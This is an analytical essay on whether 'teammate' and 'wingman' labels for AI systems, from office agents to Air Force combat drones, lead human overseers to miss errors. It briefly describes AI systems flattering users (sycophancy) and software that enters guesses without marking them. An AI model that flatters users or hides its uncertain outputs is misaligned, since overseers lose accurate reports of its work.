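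Wiles and colleagues interpret this as managers passing the work on, and HeadTopics reports that a later version calls it the "hot potato effect". But asking was often the right choice. The average manager caught only 41% of the errors, so most probably stood to gain tickets by asking. The draft reports how often managers made the right choice, either by asking after a poor review or by not asking after a good one. At org-chart firms, the "AI employee" wording raised this rate by about 17 points. For comparison, the rate averaged 58% for managers with the tool wording at other firms. The managers at org-chart firms who had the "AI employee" wording checked the work less well but were more likely to ask for help when they needed it.

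Whether the extra review makes up for the worse checking depends on how many errors the second reviewer finds, and the experiment had no second reviewers. Suppose that every second reviewer finds 37% of the remaining errors, the same share as managers at org-chart firms given the tool wording, and that good and bad first reviewers are equally likely to ask for a second review.

| | Tool wording | ALEX-3 |
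|---|---|---|
| Errors caught by the first reviewer | 37% | 30% |
| Drafts that go to a second reviewer | 50% | 72% |
| Errors caught in the end | 49% | 49% |

On these assumptions, the firm ends up with equally good documents but pays for 22 more reviews per 100 managers. If the second reviewer also reads that ALEX-3 wrote the draft, and also catches only 30% of the remaining errors, the total share of errors caught for ALEX-3 falls to 45%. It could fall further if the second reviewer assumes the first has already read the draft carefully.

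### Social loafing

People tend to put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In a 1979 study, Latané, Williams and Harkins asked people to clap and shout as loudly as they could. Each person made less noise in a group than alone, even when they only believed that others were taking part. Loafing is more tempting when nobody can tell who contributed what or when someone else seems likely to do the work.

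In 2023, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch tested whether this also happens with a robot. They had 42 people search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others got boards a robot had already inspected and marked. The robot was fairly reliable but missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, compared with 3.3 for people working with the robot. Both groups searched almost the whole surface of the boards and said they had tried hard. The researchers suggest that people with the robot kept up the physical search but paid less attention to what they were looking at.

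A manager could do the same with a draft by scrolling through every page and initialling it without taking much in. An employer who recorded time spent or pages opened would not notice, so planting a few known errors is a better test of how carefully the manager reads.

The circuit-board experiment doesn't establish that a sense of teamwork caused the lapse. People with the robot could also see that it caught most of the defects, so they may have overrelied on it because of its good record, as they might with a plain scanner. Separating the two explanations would require another group that saw the same marks on the boards but had the robot described to them as a scanner.

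The managers in the ALEX-3 experiment had no such record, because they had never worked with ALEX-3 and its drafts were full of errors. They also learned about the second reviewer only after they had finished, so expecting a later check can't have reduced their effort. If they were loafing, it was because they thought ALEX-3, as the author, shared responsibility for getting the drafts right.

But social loafing alone would predict the same carelessness with the human Alex, who shared the work just as much and could be blamed for mistakes. Managers did not review his drafts any worse on average, and at org-chart firms they seemed to review them better. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat an AI employee as neither a tool nor a person. A simpler explanation is that managers know from experience that new employees make mistakes and that it is their job to catch them, but few have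 learned the same about AI employees.

### Making a person answer for the AI's work

The researchers asked managers to divide 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leaders and anyone else. Wiles and colleagues worry about an "accountability wedge", the gap between who people feel is responsible and who can face consequences. A firm can't discipline ALEX-3, and the manager who approved its budget will still have to explain the mistakes. When the researchers asked one manager whose fault an AI's mistake is, the manager said, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Krass's article describes another manager who works with an AI agent called Kevin, and when something goes wrong there, the question is why Kevin made a mistake.

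Wiles has also speculated that managers might blame the technical team or the executives who brought in AI employees, according to Infobae's *Apenas empezamos a comprender los riesgos del uso de la IA en el trabajo* (2026), a Spanish version of the *New York Times* story. The experiment doesn't support the idea that they blame executives. At org-chart firms, managers given the tool wording assigned leaders 8% of the responsibility, and those given ALEX-3 assigned them about 3 points less, which was not a significant difference. The question did not list the technical team separately.

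It's also unclear whether feeling less responsible made managers check less. They divided the points after reviewing, so some may have given the AI more of the blame because they suspected they had done a poor job. The results for the human wording also count against a simple link. At org-chart firms, managers with Alex's drafts also took about 6 points less responsibility, but their reviews were, if anything, better.

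Wiles and colleagues recommend that firms name a person who answers for each agent's work, set minimum standards for reviewing important documents, and make sure that requests for further review add to careful checking instead of replacing it. Infobae similarly suggests that companies hold managers directly responsible for the mistakes of their AI subordinates. The idea has some support from a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, cited in the draft, which found that people examine information more carefully when they expect someone to evaluate their judgement. But the ALEX-3 experiment did not test the recommendation. None of the managers read that they would have to answer for the errors, so there is no evidence yet that naming a responsible person would restore the lost checking.

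Firms seem to need some kind of rule. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports on a survey of more than 1,000 business leaders by Wharton School researchers. Asked who should be held responsible for a serious AI mistake, about a quarter chose the employee who used the AI, another quarter chose that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the company's risk team. About 10% chose the vendor, and about as many weren't sure.

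The article also describes a large American retailer where an employee used AI to automate customer emails. Because of a mistake in the instructions, over 18,000 people received false notices about refunds or cancellations in less than six hours. Naming an owner would have settled who was accountable, but preventing the false notices would have required someone to read the messages before they went out.

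Responsibility alone may not lead to good checking. At firms without AI on the org chart, managers who saw the tool wording assigned themselves 62% of the responsibility for the documents but caught only 42% of the errors. However responsible they felt, they had 20 minutes for five documents, or four minutes each if they opened them all.

A badly designed rule could also make reviews worse. If a firm punishes managers only for the errors they miss, they have a strong incentive to flag anything doubtful and send every draft to a colleague. To discourage this, the firm could also count how often they query sound passages and request reviews. The person responsible for an agent also needs some control over it. A finance manager who must answer for an invoice agent but can't change its settings, limit its payments or switch it off can do little more than reread its work.

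A firm could also avoid the problem by sending each draft to the manager as her own document, made with software, under her own name, even if it keeps its agent on the workflow chart. At org-chart firms, managers who read that they had used an AI tool themselves caught more errors than those who read that ALEX-3 had written the same drafts.

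## Telling operators what the system cannot do

A manager responsible for an invoice agent needs to know where it tends to go wrong so that she can check its work sensibly. Several critics of team language argue that the word "teammate" hides these weaknesses by suggesting abilities the agent lacks. This concern is separate from the one about blame, because she may feel entirely responsible for the agent's work and still check the wrong parts of it.

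### How team language could hide limits

People expect a colleague to share their goals, have common sense and speak up when a task is too hard. If a firm calls its software a teammate, a manager may expect the same of it, though it may do none of these things. She then skips the checks that a good colleague would make unnecessary, and misses errors that a colleague would have prevented or reported.

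The expectation of a warning is probably the most harmful, because it leads operators to assume that unflagged work is sound. A new clerk who can't read a handwritten total will usually ask someone, but software may just enter its best guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 invoices are too hard for whoever processes them. A clerk who flags nine of the ten leaves one hard invoice among the 91 she doesn't flag, or about 1%. Software that flags only two leaves eight among 98, or about 8%. A manager who trusts the software's unflagged invoices as much as the clerk's will underestimate the risk by a factor of about seven.

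Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, describe how people often work out what a teammate is thinking by considering how they would think themselves. This usually fails with machines and makes such mistakes more likely. For example, a manager who struggles to read smudged invoices might check those carefully, while the software reads them easily but confuses the day and month on a clean one.

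AI systems may also fail to point out users' mistakes. In HR Reporter's *AI as 'teammate'?*, the computing scientist Nicholas Vincent says that good mentors point out your bad ideas, whereas current AI systems tend to tell you what you want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. A manager who treats an AI's approval of her budget as a colleague's second opinion may therefore wrongly assume that the budget has been checked.

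### Robots, supertools and false peers

Groom and Nass made an early version of the argument about robots in 2007. They doubted robots would succeed as teammates because robots lack a sense of self and humanlike mental models, the internal pictures people use to understand a task and one another. *Cybernetic Models of Existing and Proposed Human-Robot Interaction Structures* draws on their work to argue that researchers had made the "robot teammate" a guiding goal without properly considering what people would need and expect from one.

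Groom and Nass predicted that people would find robots untrustworthy and reject them from their teams, which would be a form of underreliance. This is consistent with overreliance if the two occur at different times. An operator may rely too much on a "teammate" until it fails in a way no colleague would, then stop using it even for work it does well.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is more concerned with designers. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) quotes his 2021 argument that the teammate metaphor encourages them to copy human abilities instead of using what is distinctive about computers. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), he wants people to talk about "powerful tool-like appliances", or supertools, instead. He expects this language to lead to predictable systems that make clear who is responsible. On this view, the teammate metaphor can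 create limits in a system as well as hide them. For example, a team building a friendly digital clerk may focus on conversation and never build a screen that shows which figures the software could not read.

Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson object to the words "collaboration" and "co-worker" for machines. They argue that collaboration implies partners of similar status, who can act intentionally or bear moral responsibility in comparable ways, according to *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), a summary of their article by CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn. A machine may choose how to reach a goal, but the goal is always chosen by at least one person, whose interests may differ from those of the people working with the machine. Most AI "co-workers" will probably belong to the workers' employers.

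Their argument implies that telling operators about a system's limits would have to include who set its target and what the target is, as well as its technical weaknesses. Suppose a hospital introduces a scheduling "teammate" that its managers have set to reduce overtime. Nurses who assume that it shares their goals may accept a rota that leaves a ward short of experienced staff, even though the software has worked perfectly.

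*Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* (2023) questions whether AI behaves like a human collaborator in all important respects, and points out that language models learn only from language. A clerk might know that a delivery never arrived because she walked past the empty loading bay, but a language model has that information only if someone has written it down. Sedlakova (2026) warns that words such as "understanding" and "caring" often refer to simulated patterns of conversation and can mislead people about what AI can do.

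In *Can AI Make the Team*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni also calls the word "partner" a mistake. He says that people have feelings to consider, but only the answers matter with an "inhuman partner". A manager who takes this view can ask an AI to recalculate the same total five times without worrying about offending it.

### What a machine needs to be a team player

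Klein and colleagues ask what would make automation a good team player, starting from how people work together. Members of a team make a "Basic Compact", an often unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals and prevent breakdowns in coordination. They must also be able to predict and direct one another, and must maintain a shared understanding of the situation. Anyone who intends to drop out must tell the others.

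From this, Klein and colleagues derive ten challenges for machines. A machine must, for example, make its status and intentions obvious, help to direct people's attention, negotiate goals when circumstances change, and keep the effort of coordinating low. It must also signal when it is unable or unwilling to participate fully. Critics say the word "teammate" wrongly leads people to expect this of a machine, whereas Klein and colleagues would require the machine to do it.

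When ice builds up on an aircraft's wing, the automation can compensate for the uneven lift without showing the crew that it is doing so. The crew may learn of the trouble only when the automation nears the limit of what it can correct, and then take over too late or unprepared. Problems like this have contributed to several aviation accidents and incidents. Automation that showed the crew how much it was correcting to keep the wings level would be a better teammate, whether or not they called it one.

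Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, reduce the requirements for such systems to two. Users must be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily when they need to step in. Designers have to build in both from the start, so a firm can't add them by renaming the product.

Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the agreements that people make with one another. They thought some future machines might be team members in the way that a young child or a novice can be, taking language literally and having little ability to anticipate. Software has since become much better at conversation, but that does not mean it can report its own failures. Samu, Khan and colleagues' 2026 review of decision-support research, *AI as Teammate or Tool?*, describes a "fluency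 trap" that often raises trust without improving decisions.

### Good teams know each member's limits

Supporters of team language reply that teammates don't have to be equally good at everything. A surgeon, for example, doesn't expect the anaesthetist to operate. Bendell and colleagues (2025) explain that people can work as a team with only partly overlapping knowledge if they understand one another's skills well enough. That understanding may cover each member's role, abilities and resources.

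A post in *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a discussion among human factors researchers, notes that people who accept machines as teammates often point to search and rescue teams of people and dogs. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* reports that some researchers don't think a teammate needs human DNA, humanlike performance or perfect performance. In a 2018 model, Wynne and Lyons treat "teammate-likeness" as a matter of degree that depends on how the operator perceives the machine, including its apparent good will and how much the two depend on each other.

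This argument is a good defence of calling some machines teammates, but a weaker defence of introducing an unfamiliar machine that way. A handler learns what her dog can do by training with it, and even a stranger knows that a dog can't read a map. Most office workers have no comparable knowledge of a new invoice agent. If good teams know their members' limits, a firm that calls its software a teammate has more reason to explain the software's limits, and the label alone doesn't explain them.

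The word "tool" can also mislead people, for instance by suggesting that a language model is as exact and consistent as a calculator. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* reports another objection, that supporters of the tool metaphor tend to illustrate it with much simpler tasks than those "teammate" is meant for.

Some workers also become more cautious when an AI seems like a teammate. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, designers and developers described delaying, restricting or avoiding capable systems when they couldn't establish who was accountable. One researcher said that once a system starts to feel like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Participants were more comfortable with an AI collaborator for brainstorming, where a person would interpret the output before anyone used it. The interviews suggest that team language doesn't always lower people's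 guard, but participants worried mostly about accountability rather than specific things the system couldn't do.

### Sidekicks and other middle terms

*Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The title is about which kind of AI designers should make, while the abstract is about how people should view it. The answers can differ. A firm could build invoice software that reports its own failures, as Klein and colleagues want, and still introduce it to staff as a tool. It could also give a friendly name to software that doesn't report its failures.

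In *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate*, Bruni and colleagues propose a term between "tool" and "teammate": "sidekick", taken from popular and literary culture. A sidekick both does work and helps someone else do it. They applied the idea to intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance and missile defence, and report that it produced design ideas that earlier approaches would not have yielded.

"Sidekick" makes it clearer than "teammate" who is in charge. But sidekicks in stories are usually loyal, sensible and quick to warn of danger, so the word encourages the same assumptions that worry the critics. It may be more useful to designers, who can ask which tasks the system should do and which it should help with, than to operators. A maintenance engineer who is told that the software is her "sidekick", "support" or "assistant" still doesn't know which faults it misses.

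How an operator thinks of a system may matter most when they disagree, since a disagreement is often the first sign that one of them has reached a limit. In *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) propose that people who see an AI as an advanced tool treat a disagreement as a technical matter and examine the evidence and methods. People who see it as humanlike may take it personally and decide that the machine is being unsupportive. A manager who disagrees with her AI agent over a payment is more likely to find a misread total if she looks at the invoice than if she wonders about the agent's attitude. Matthews and colleagues call the theory preliminary and say that evidence about humanlike conflicts with AI is limited.

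### Evidence that a label hides limits

To test the argument directly, researchers would give people the same system under different descriptions and ask what they think it can't do. Few experiments come close to this. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) examined how the metaphors used to describe an AI agent shape people's expectations before they use it, and how those expectations affect their later evaluations. This supports the first step of the argument, that a description creates expectations. It doesn't show whether people then overlook particular failures, because someone can have high hopes for an agent and still check its work.

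Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, tested how easily people form a team with a computer. They varied whether 56 people shared a team identity with the computer and whether they depended on it. Those who read that they were interdependent with the computer came to see themselves as part of a team with it. Like the ship-defence game, this suggests that team feeling is easy to create in a laboratory, but such a feeling is different from being mistaken about what the machine can do.

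Descriptions don't always change people's reactions. *LaMPost* (2022) tested an email-writing aid for adults with dyslexia, introducing it to some users with AI metaphors and to others without. The hypothesis was that people who knew that AI powered the aid would feel less in control, but no rating differed significantly between the groups. A few people in the group without AI metaphors assumed that it was AI anyway. Users may already have beliefs about a product's limits that a short introduction doesn't change.

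In the earlier experiments on labels, students credited an AI "teammate" with more agency than an AI "tool", even though the systems were essentially the same. But a general rating of agency doesn't show which failures they would overlook. The ALEX-3 experiment counts slightly against the argument. If the label hid the system's limits, managers should have been more confident in the system's drafts, but the label did not significantly raise their confidence.

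Surveys of attitudes to AI don't settle the matter either. HR Reporter describes an Upwork survey of 2,500 knowledge workers in which 90% viewed AI as a coworker, but people can call someone a coworker and still know which of that person's figures to double-check. The hidden-limits argument is plausible, and each step has some support, but the experiments have not yet shown that a team label gives operators a mistaken belief about a system that then causes them to miss an error.

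### Stating accuracy, showing confidence and practising on failures

Whatever effect the teammate label has, an organisation can tell operators about a system's limits directly, most simply by stating how often it is right. In 2019, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach found that people's trust in a model was affected by both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed, and that the observed accuracy could change the effect of the stated figure. A stated figure is therefore most useful before operators have seen much of the system's work, and it will lose credibility if it turns out to be wrong.

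A single accuracy figure also doesn't show where the mistakes are. Suppose invoice software reads 95% of 1,000 invoices correctly. It misreads 9 of the 900 typed invoices and 41 of the 100 handwritten ones. A reviewer has time to check 100 invoices and notices every mistake in them. If she knows only the overall accuracy and picks invoices at random, she will find about 5 mistakes. If she knows that most mistakes are on handwritten invoices, she can check those and find 41.

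The software could instead show a confidence score for each answer. In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that these scores helped people calibrate their trust, but this wasn't enough to improve their decisions. Similarly, in Ma and colleagues' income-prediction experiment, people who saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence were right about as often as people working alone. One reason may be that a low score gives an operator grounds to doubt the answer but doesn't give her a better one. Scores also help only if they are accurate. If the software shows 99% confidence in a total it has misread, she is less likely to notice the mistake.

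Designers often set an alarm to sound when such a score falls below a fixed level. Klein and colleagues warn that rigid thresholds tend to make an agent alert people too often and too soon, or too late and too little. A reviewer who gets 200 warnings a day may start to dismiss them all without reading them.

A more general approach is transparency, in which the system reports information such as its goals, its reasoning and its assessment of the situation. Matthews and colleagues report that transparency improved trust calibration and performance in studies from various fields, but not in all of them. They add that watching a machine-learning system at work may mostly add to users' workload, because its inner workings are so hard to interpret. An invoice reviewer would probably find a blank field marked "could not read" more useful than an account of how the software processes images.

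People can also learn about a system's failures by experiencing them. In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that people who experienced rare failures of an aid during training checked it more thoroughly afterwards, although the training did not eliminate complacency. If trainees see the software fail only on easy invoices, they may conclude that it is useless for hard ones, as Madhavan and colleagues' work on easy errors suggests. A fairer set of training examples would include a case the software handles well, a typical failure and a failure that looks like a success, such as a wrong total in a perfectly filled-in form.

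There is less evidence about plain descriptions of what a system is for and how it works. The most relevant result is that people relied less on inconsistent answers after watching Chen and colleagues' machine video. Such a description may also help with failures nobody has seen yet, which a list of known failures can't do.

### One system, two introductions

Suppose that the firm with the invoice software has to announce it to the accounts department. It could write this:

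> Meet Robin, the newest member of the accounts team! Robin reads every invoice, matches it to the purchase order and looks for anything unusual. Robin never takes a day off, so you can concentrate on the decisions that need you. If you want help, just ask.

Or it could write this:

> From Monday, invoice software will match incoming invoices to purchase orders and prepare payments for you to approve. We tested it on 1,000 of last year's invoices. It misread 9 of the 900 typed ones and 41 of the 100 handwritten ones. When it can't read a figure, it enters its best guess without marking it as a guess. It does not check bank details or compare invoices from different branches of a supplier. Please check every handwritten invoice against the original, and phone the supplier about any change of bank details. Priya in accounts payable can change its settings or switch it off.

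Both introductions could be true, since Robin does read every invoice and might well notice some unusual ones. The first misleads people mostly by omitting details, which they then fill in from what they know about colleagues.

| What the reader wants to know | Likely inference from the Robin announcement | What the other announcement tells her |
|---|---|---|
| Will it tell me if it can't read something? | Yes, as a colleague would | No, it guesses |
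| Will it notice a change of bank details? | Probably, because that is unusual | No, so phone the supplier |
| Which invoices should I check? | Few or none, because Robin has read them | All the handwritten ones |
| Can it pay an invoice without me? | Unclear | No |
| Whom do I ask if it goes wrong? | Robin | Priya |

The second announcement also contains far more information, so the comparison doesn't show that the name Robin causes the problem. A firm could keep the name and add the facts: "Robin misread 41 of 100 handwritten invoices and will not tell you when it is guessing." Readers might then know just as much about what to check, but they might also find it harder to believe that a member of the team would guess without telling them. The evidence on the remedies above doesn't directly show whether stating a system's limits cancels the effect of a misleading label.

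The longer announcement also has drawbacks. Many people will skim it, as many of the students did in the label experiments. Some readers may remember only that the software misreads handwriting and start retyping the typed invoices, even though it gets 99% of those right. The firm can reduce both problems by repeating each limit where it applies, for example with a note beside every handwritten invoice asking the reviewer to check the software's reading against the original. It also has to repeat the test after each update, because an outdated error rate can mislead reviewers as much as a friendly name can.

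## Calling a combat aircraft a wingman

Fighter pilots may soon fly beside aircraft that have no one on board. Journalists and some officers call such an aircraft a "loyal wingman". The US Air Force's official term is Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), which covers jet-powered drones that fly with crewed fighters and carry sensors and weapons for them. A pilot who misjudges one of these aircraft may not get the chance to correct the mistake, unlike an accounts clerk who trusts invoice software too much and can often correct the payment later.

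Most teammate labels give little indication of what the teammate does, but a wingman has well-known duties. This makes it easier to compare what the machine does with what its label implies.

### What a human wingman does

Fighters usually fly in pairs, with a flight lead and a wingman. The lead plans the mission, navigates and makes the main tactical decisions. The wingman's first duty is to hold her position, close enough to help the lead but far enough to avoid a collision. From there she searches the parts of the sky that the lead can't watch, especially behind the lead's aircraft.

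The two pilots also protect each other, which aviators call mutual support. If an enemy gets behind the lead, the wingman attacks it or forces it to turn away, and the lead does the same for the wingman.

During the flight, the lead gives short radio calls and relies on the wingman to understand the purpose behind them. If the plan fails, the wingman has to work out what the lead would want. She is also expected to report threats the lead has missed and to warn the lead when her fuel reaches the agreed limit, and she can stop a training fight that is becoming dangerous. After landing, the lead can ask her why she did something.

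### Which aircraft are flying, and who controls them

The air force is testing two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* (Seck, 2026) reports that the air force chose both companies on June 16, 2026, to build production versions. Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026) reports that the service has since named the aircraft Vengeance and Fury and wants at least 500 in service by 2032. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* gives an eventual goal of 1,000.

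Each aircraft has two layers of software. The flight autonomy keeps it flying safely, and the mission autonomy supplies the tactics that a pilot would otherwise provide. Officers explained this division in the Air & Space Forces Association's February 2026 panel *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force*. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commanded the air force's Experimental Operations Unit, described the mission autonomy as "essentially the pilot in the seat". In the main pairings, Collins provides the mission autonomy for General Atomics' aircraft and Shield AI provides it for Anduril's.

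A human pilot in another aircraft gives the orders. In a February test, an F-22 pilot commanded a stand-in, an older General Atomics drone called the MQ-20. AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026) reports that the pilot could move its waypoints, send it on patrol and give it "threat engagement tasks". In October, an F-22 pilot directed a real YFQ-44A for the first time. According to ExecutiveGov, the pilot gave broad instructions, and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

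Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Shield AI's software has since enabled several of the aircraft to fly in formation and use tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. According to El Balad's *لأول مرة.. أمريكا تدفع بطائرات قتالية ذاتية التشغيل في مناورات عسكرية واسعة*, a YFQ-44A fired a missile at a digital target in July, and a YFQ-42A did the same around the start of December.

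On December 3, the air force confirmed that CCAs had left Nevada for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that flight trackers spotted two of each type landing in Florida. The air force doesn't expect to field the aircraft operationally until towards the end of the decade.

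### Comparing the drone with a wingman

The table sets the duties of a human wingman beside what officials and test reports describe.

| Duty | Human wingman | Collaborative Combat Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Holding position | Keeps formation and avoids collisions | Flies in formation on command |
| Following the lead's intent | Acts on short calls and infers the rest | Turns broad orders into manoeuvres, within limits that are still under test |
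| Lookout | Searches for threats and reports them without being asked | Carries extra sensors |
| Mutual support | Protects the lead, who protects her in return | Takes risks so that the crewed aircraft doesn't have to |
| Firing weapons | Uses her own judgement within the plan and the rules | Needs a person's consent |
| Speaking up | Questions orders and reports problems | Sends feedback on the commands it receives |
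| Explaining afterwards | Answers the lead's questions | Leaves data that engineers must interpret |

The drones are most like wingmen in how they hold position. In the U.S. Air Force's *CCA Background Briefing Transcript* (2022), Major General Scott Jobe described how an F-35 pilot might take control of a drone and tell it to fly in formation with her.

The drones also follow higher-level orders than a remotely piloted aircraft does. The pilot in the October test didn't steer the drone. But turning an order into manoeuvres is easier than working out what the lead pilot would want when the order no longer makes sense. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* notes that the air force still has to establish the limits of the drone's tactical autonomy and how it will perform under electronic interference or when its instructions stop arriving.

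A human wingman whose radio fails can still see the lead's aircraft, remember the briefing and make a sensible guess about what to do. A pilot who thinks of the drone as a wingman may expect the same of it, but its behaviour will depend on what its engineers prepared it for. This difference is serious because an enemy will probably try to jam the connection when the pilot most needs help.

Sensors alone don't make the drone a good lookout either. They may detect an approaching missile, but a lookout also has to decide that the lead pilot needs to know and interrupt her. If the drone only adds a track to a crowded display, she may not notice it. A pilot who expects a wingman's warning could take the lack of one to mean the sky is clear, just as the manager of the invoice software might assume an unflagged invoice was correct.

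Wingmen support each other, so the label may mislead the pilot about her own duties as well as the drone's. Jobe explained that CCAs let commanders manage risk differently, because a human pilot doesn't have to enter a fight she might not survive. Slides in the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* list "risk-tolerant platforms" among the programme's features. A lead should defend a human wingman but may be right to abandon a drone. If she thinks of the drone as a comrade, she might turn back for it and put herself in danger. This is speculation, since these aircraft have not yet fought alongside crewed fighters.

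The rule on weapons makes the drone less independent than a human wingman. At the 2022 briefing, Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel said that a person would consent to weapons leaving the aircraft. Jobe expected to have a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future". After the July missile test, a summary in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* emphasised human oversight of weapon release. "Oversight" is looser than "consent", because a person can oversee a launch without approving it in advance. The difference may only be in the wording, but a pilot needs to know whether a launch requires prior approval.

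### Asking a drone why

Jensen wants pilots to be able to question the drone after a flight. In a normal debriefing, he said, pilots can look a wingman in the eye and keep asking why until they find the original mistake, whether in what she saw, what she decided or how she carried it out. When his unit tried to review the mission software, engineers had to search through the code, an approach he said would not work in a pilots' debriefing.

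He hopes a large language model will be able to explain what the software did at a given moment and why. This could make the drone seem more like a wingman without making it easier to understand. A language model that didn't make the original decision might give a convincing but wrong reason, and a pilot could trust the drone because of it.

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who managed the air force's purchases of fighters and advanced aircraft, said his team was working out which commands and which parts of the software's logic it could extract for the debriefing. That is a sounder starting point, because a language model's fluency would do less harm if the model only summarised these records and pilots could check the summary against them.

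### Loyal to whom?

"Loyal" is a poor description of how the air force plans to use these aircraft. Jensen expects dozens of people to interact with a single drone on one mission, as pilots hand it to one another. The drone may also take off from a different base and meet the crewed fighters in the air. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center* argues that the mission leader should control the drones when a task needs quick adjustments, but that command centres should direct missions that depend on concentrating forces. On a centrally directed mission, the pilot flying nearest to a drone might not be its lead.

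Passing a drone between pilots matters for trust because a pilot can learn the habits of a wingman she flies with regularly. If she takes over a drone halfway through a mission, she also needs to know what the previous pilot told it to do and which orders still apply.

The label also hides some of the aircraft's advantages. Jensen pointed out that the aircraft needs no food, crew rest or practice flights to stay proficient. A planner who pictured a human wingman might limit it to a human's working hours and lose much of its usefulness.

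### Wingman, quarterback, fighter or truck

Officials use different names for these aircraft. "Loyal wingman" was the term for an Australian project, and in 2022 Jobe attributed it to Australia, referring to the "concept that they call 'loyal wingman'". He told reporters to think of the CCA as "an extension to your weapons bay". Kunkel later used both ideas, saying, according to MeriTalk, that he had wanted a "loyal wingman or this truck that had extra missiles" and that this was much of what the CCA had become.

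Brigadier General David Epperson, commander of the Air Force Warfare Center, made the clearest argument against "wingman" on the 2026 panel. He said that people first thought of the CCA as a "welded wingman" that would fill the empty places in a normal formation, with perhaps one crewed aircraft and three drones. He expects something much more fluid, and warned against assuming that pilots should use the drones as they have always used fighters. His concern is similar to Shneiderman's criticism of "teammate".

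Epperson was talking about tactics. He did not claim that the word "wingman" makes pilots trust the aircraft too much, so citing him as evidence of overreliance would go beyond his point.

The air force increasingly calls the controlling pilot a "quarterback", after the player who directs the attack in American football. *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that F-22 pilots will be the first airborne quarterbacks for CCAs. The word makes clear that the human directs the drones, and it allows for several drones doing different jobs. But a quarterback's teammates are people who can improvise when a play fails, so the new metaphor may lead to some of the same mistaken expectations as "wingman".

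The aircraft is now formally classed as a fighter, which is what the F in its designation stands for. *America's First Unmanned Fighters Are Here*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that General David Allvin, then the air force's chief of staff, said in 2025 that the designation was "maybe just symbolic" but showed the world that a new chapter of air warfare had begun. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink called the aircraft "autonomous fighters" in September 2026. The word "fighter" describes the mission, but a pilot can learn little from it about who makes the decisions.

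"Wingman" also has defenders. The Belfer Center's *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (2025) uses the word to argue that the drones will support human pilots and won't replace them any time soon. On this view, the word reassures pilots about their place in the air force. It might reassure them more than "autonomous fighter", which sounds more like a replacement. Teammate framing may have the opposite effect in offices, since employees in Flathmann and colleagues' studies felt slightly less secure in their jobs when an AI was called a teammate instead of a tool.

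The term remains common outside the air force's formal names. NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command, says in an illustration caption that uncrewed systems "serve as wingmen". Warner (2026) wrote in the newspaper *Stars and Stripes* in July about a "loyal wingman" system. A pilot may therefore hear the same aircraft described in several ways, and officially dropping the word would not make her forget it.

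### Trust that comes from a record

The officers on the panel expected trust to come from experience. Jensen said pilots learn to trust the aircraft by seeing it do what they expect "over and over again". Epperson said trust takes repeated practice and doesn't come from a single event.

Helfrich said that while his team was designing the control screen, pilots at first wanted to see all the available information and control every detail of the drone's behaviour. After watching it work hundreds of times in a virtual environment, he said, they asked for less information and gave it broader instructions, like plays in a game.

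This story is encouraging, but it comes from an official responsible for the programme, and he gave no figures for the pilots or their errors. The pilots may have learned that the drone was reliable enough to need less attention. Or they may have stopped checking because they were busy, which would fit Helfrich's remark that the change was especially noticeable during more demanding tasks. It would also match the 1993 study in which busy people missed many of a reliable machine's failures.

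Suppose that the drone has completed 300 virtual runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a record would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so a pilot can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1% in those conditions. Live flights are better evidence about combat, but there are far fewer of them. After 10 live flights without a failure, a pilot can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 26%.

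The record also applies to a particular version of the software. In February 2026, engineers switched a CCA from one company's mission autonomy to another's during a single flight. Jensen hopes that pilots will eventually be able to report a problem after landing and fly with a corrected version the next morning. This would fix faults quickly, but some of the old record would not apply to the new version. Changing the software is like replacing a human wingman with a different pilot and still using the first pilot's name.

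### Trust that comes from the name

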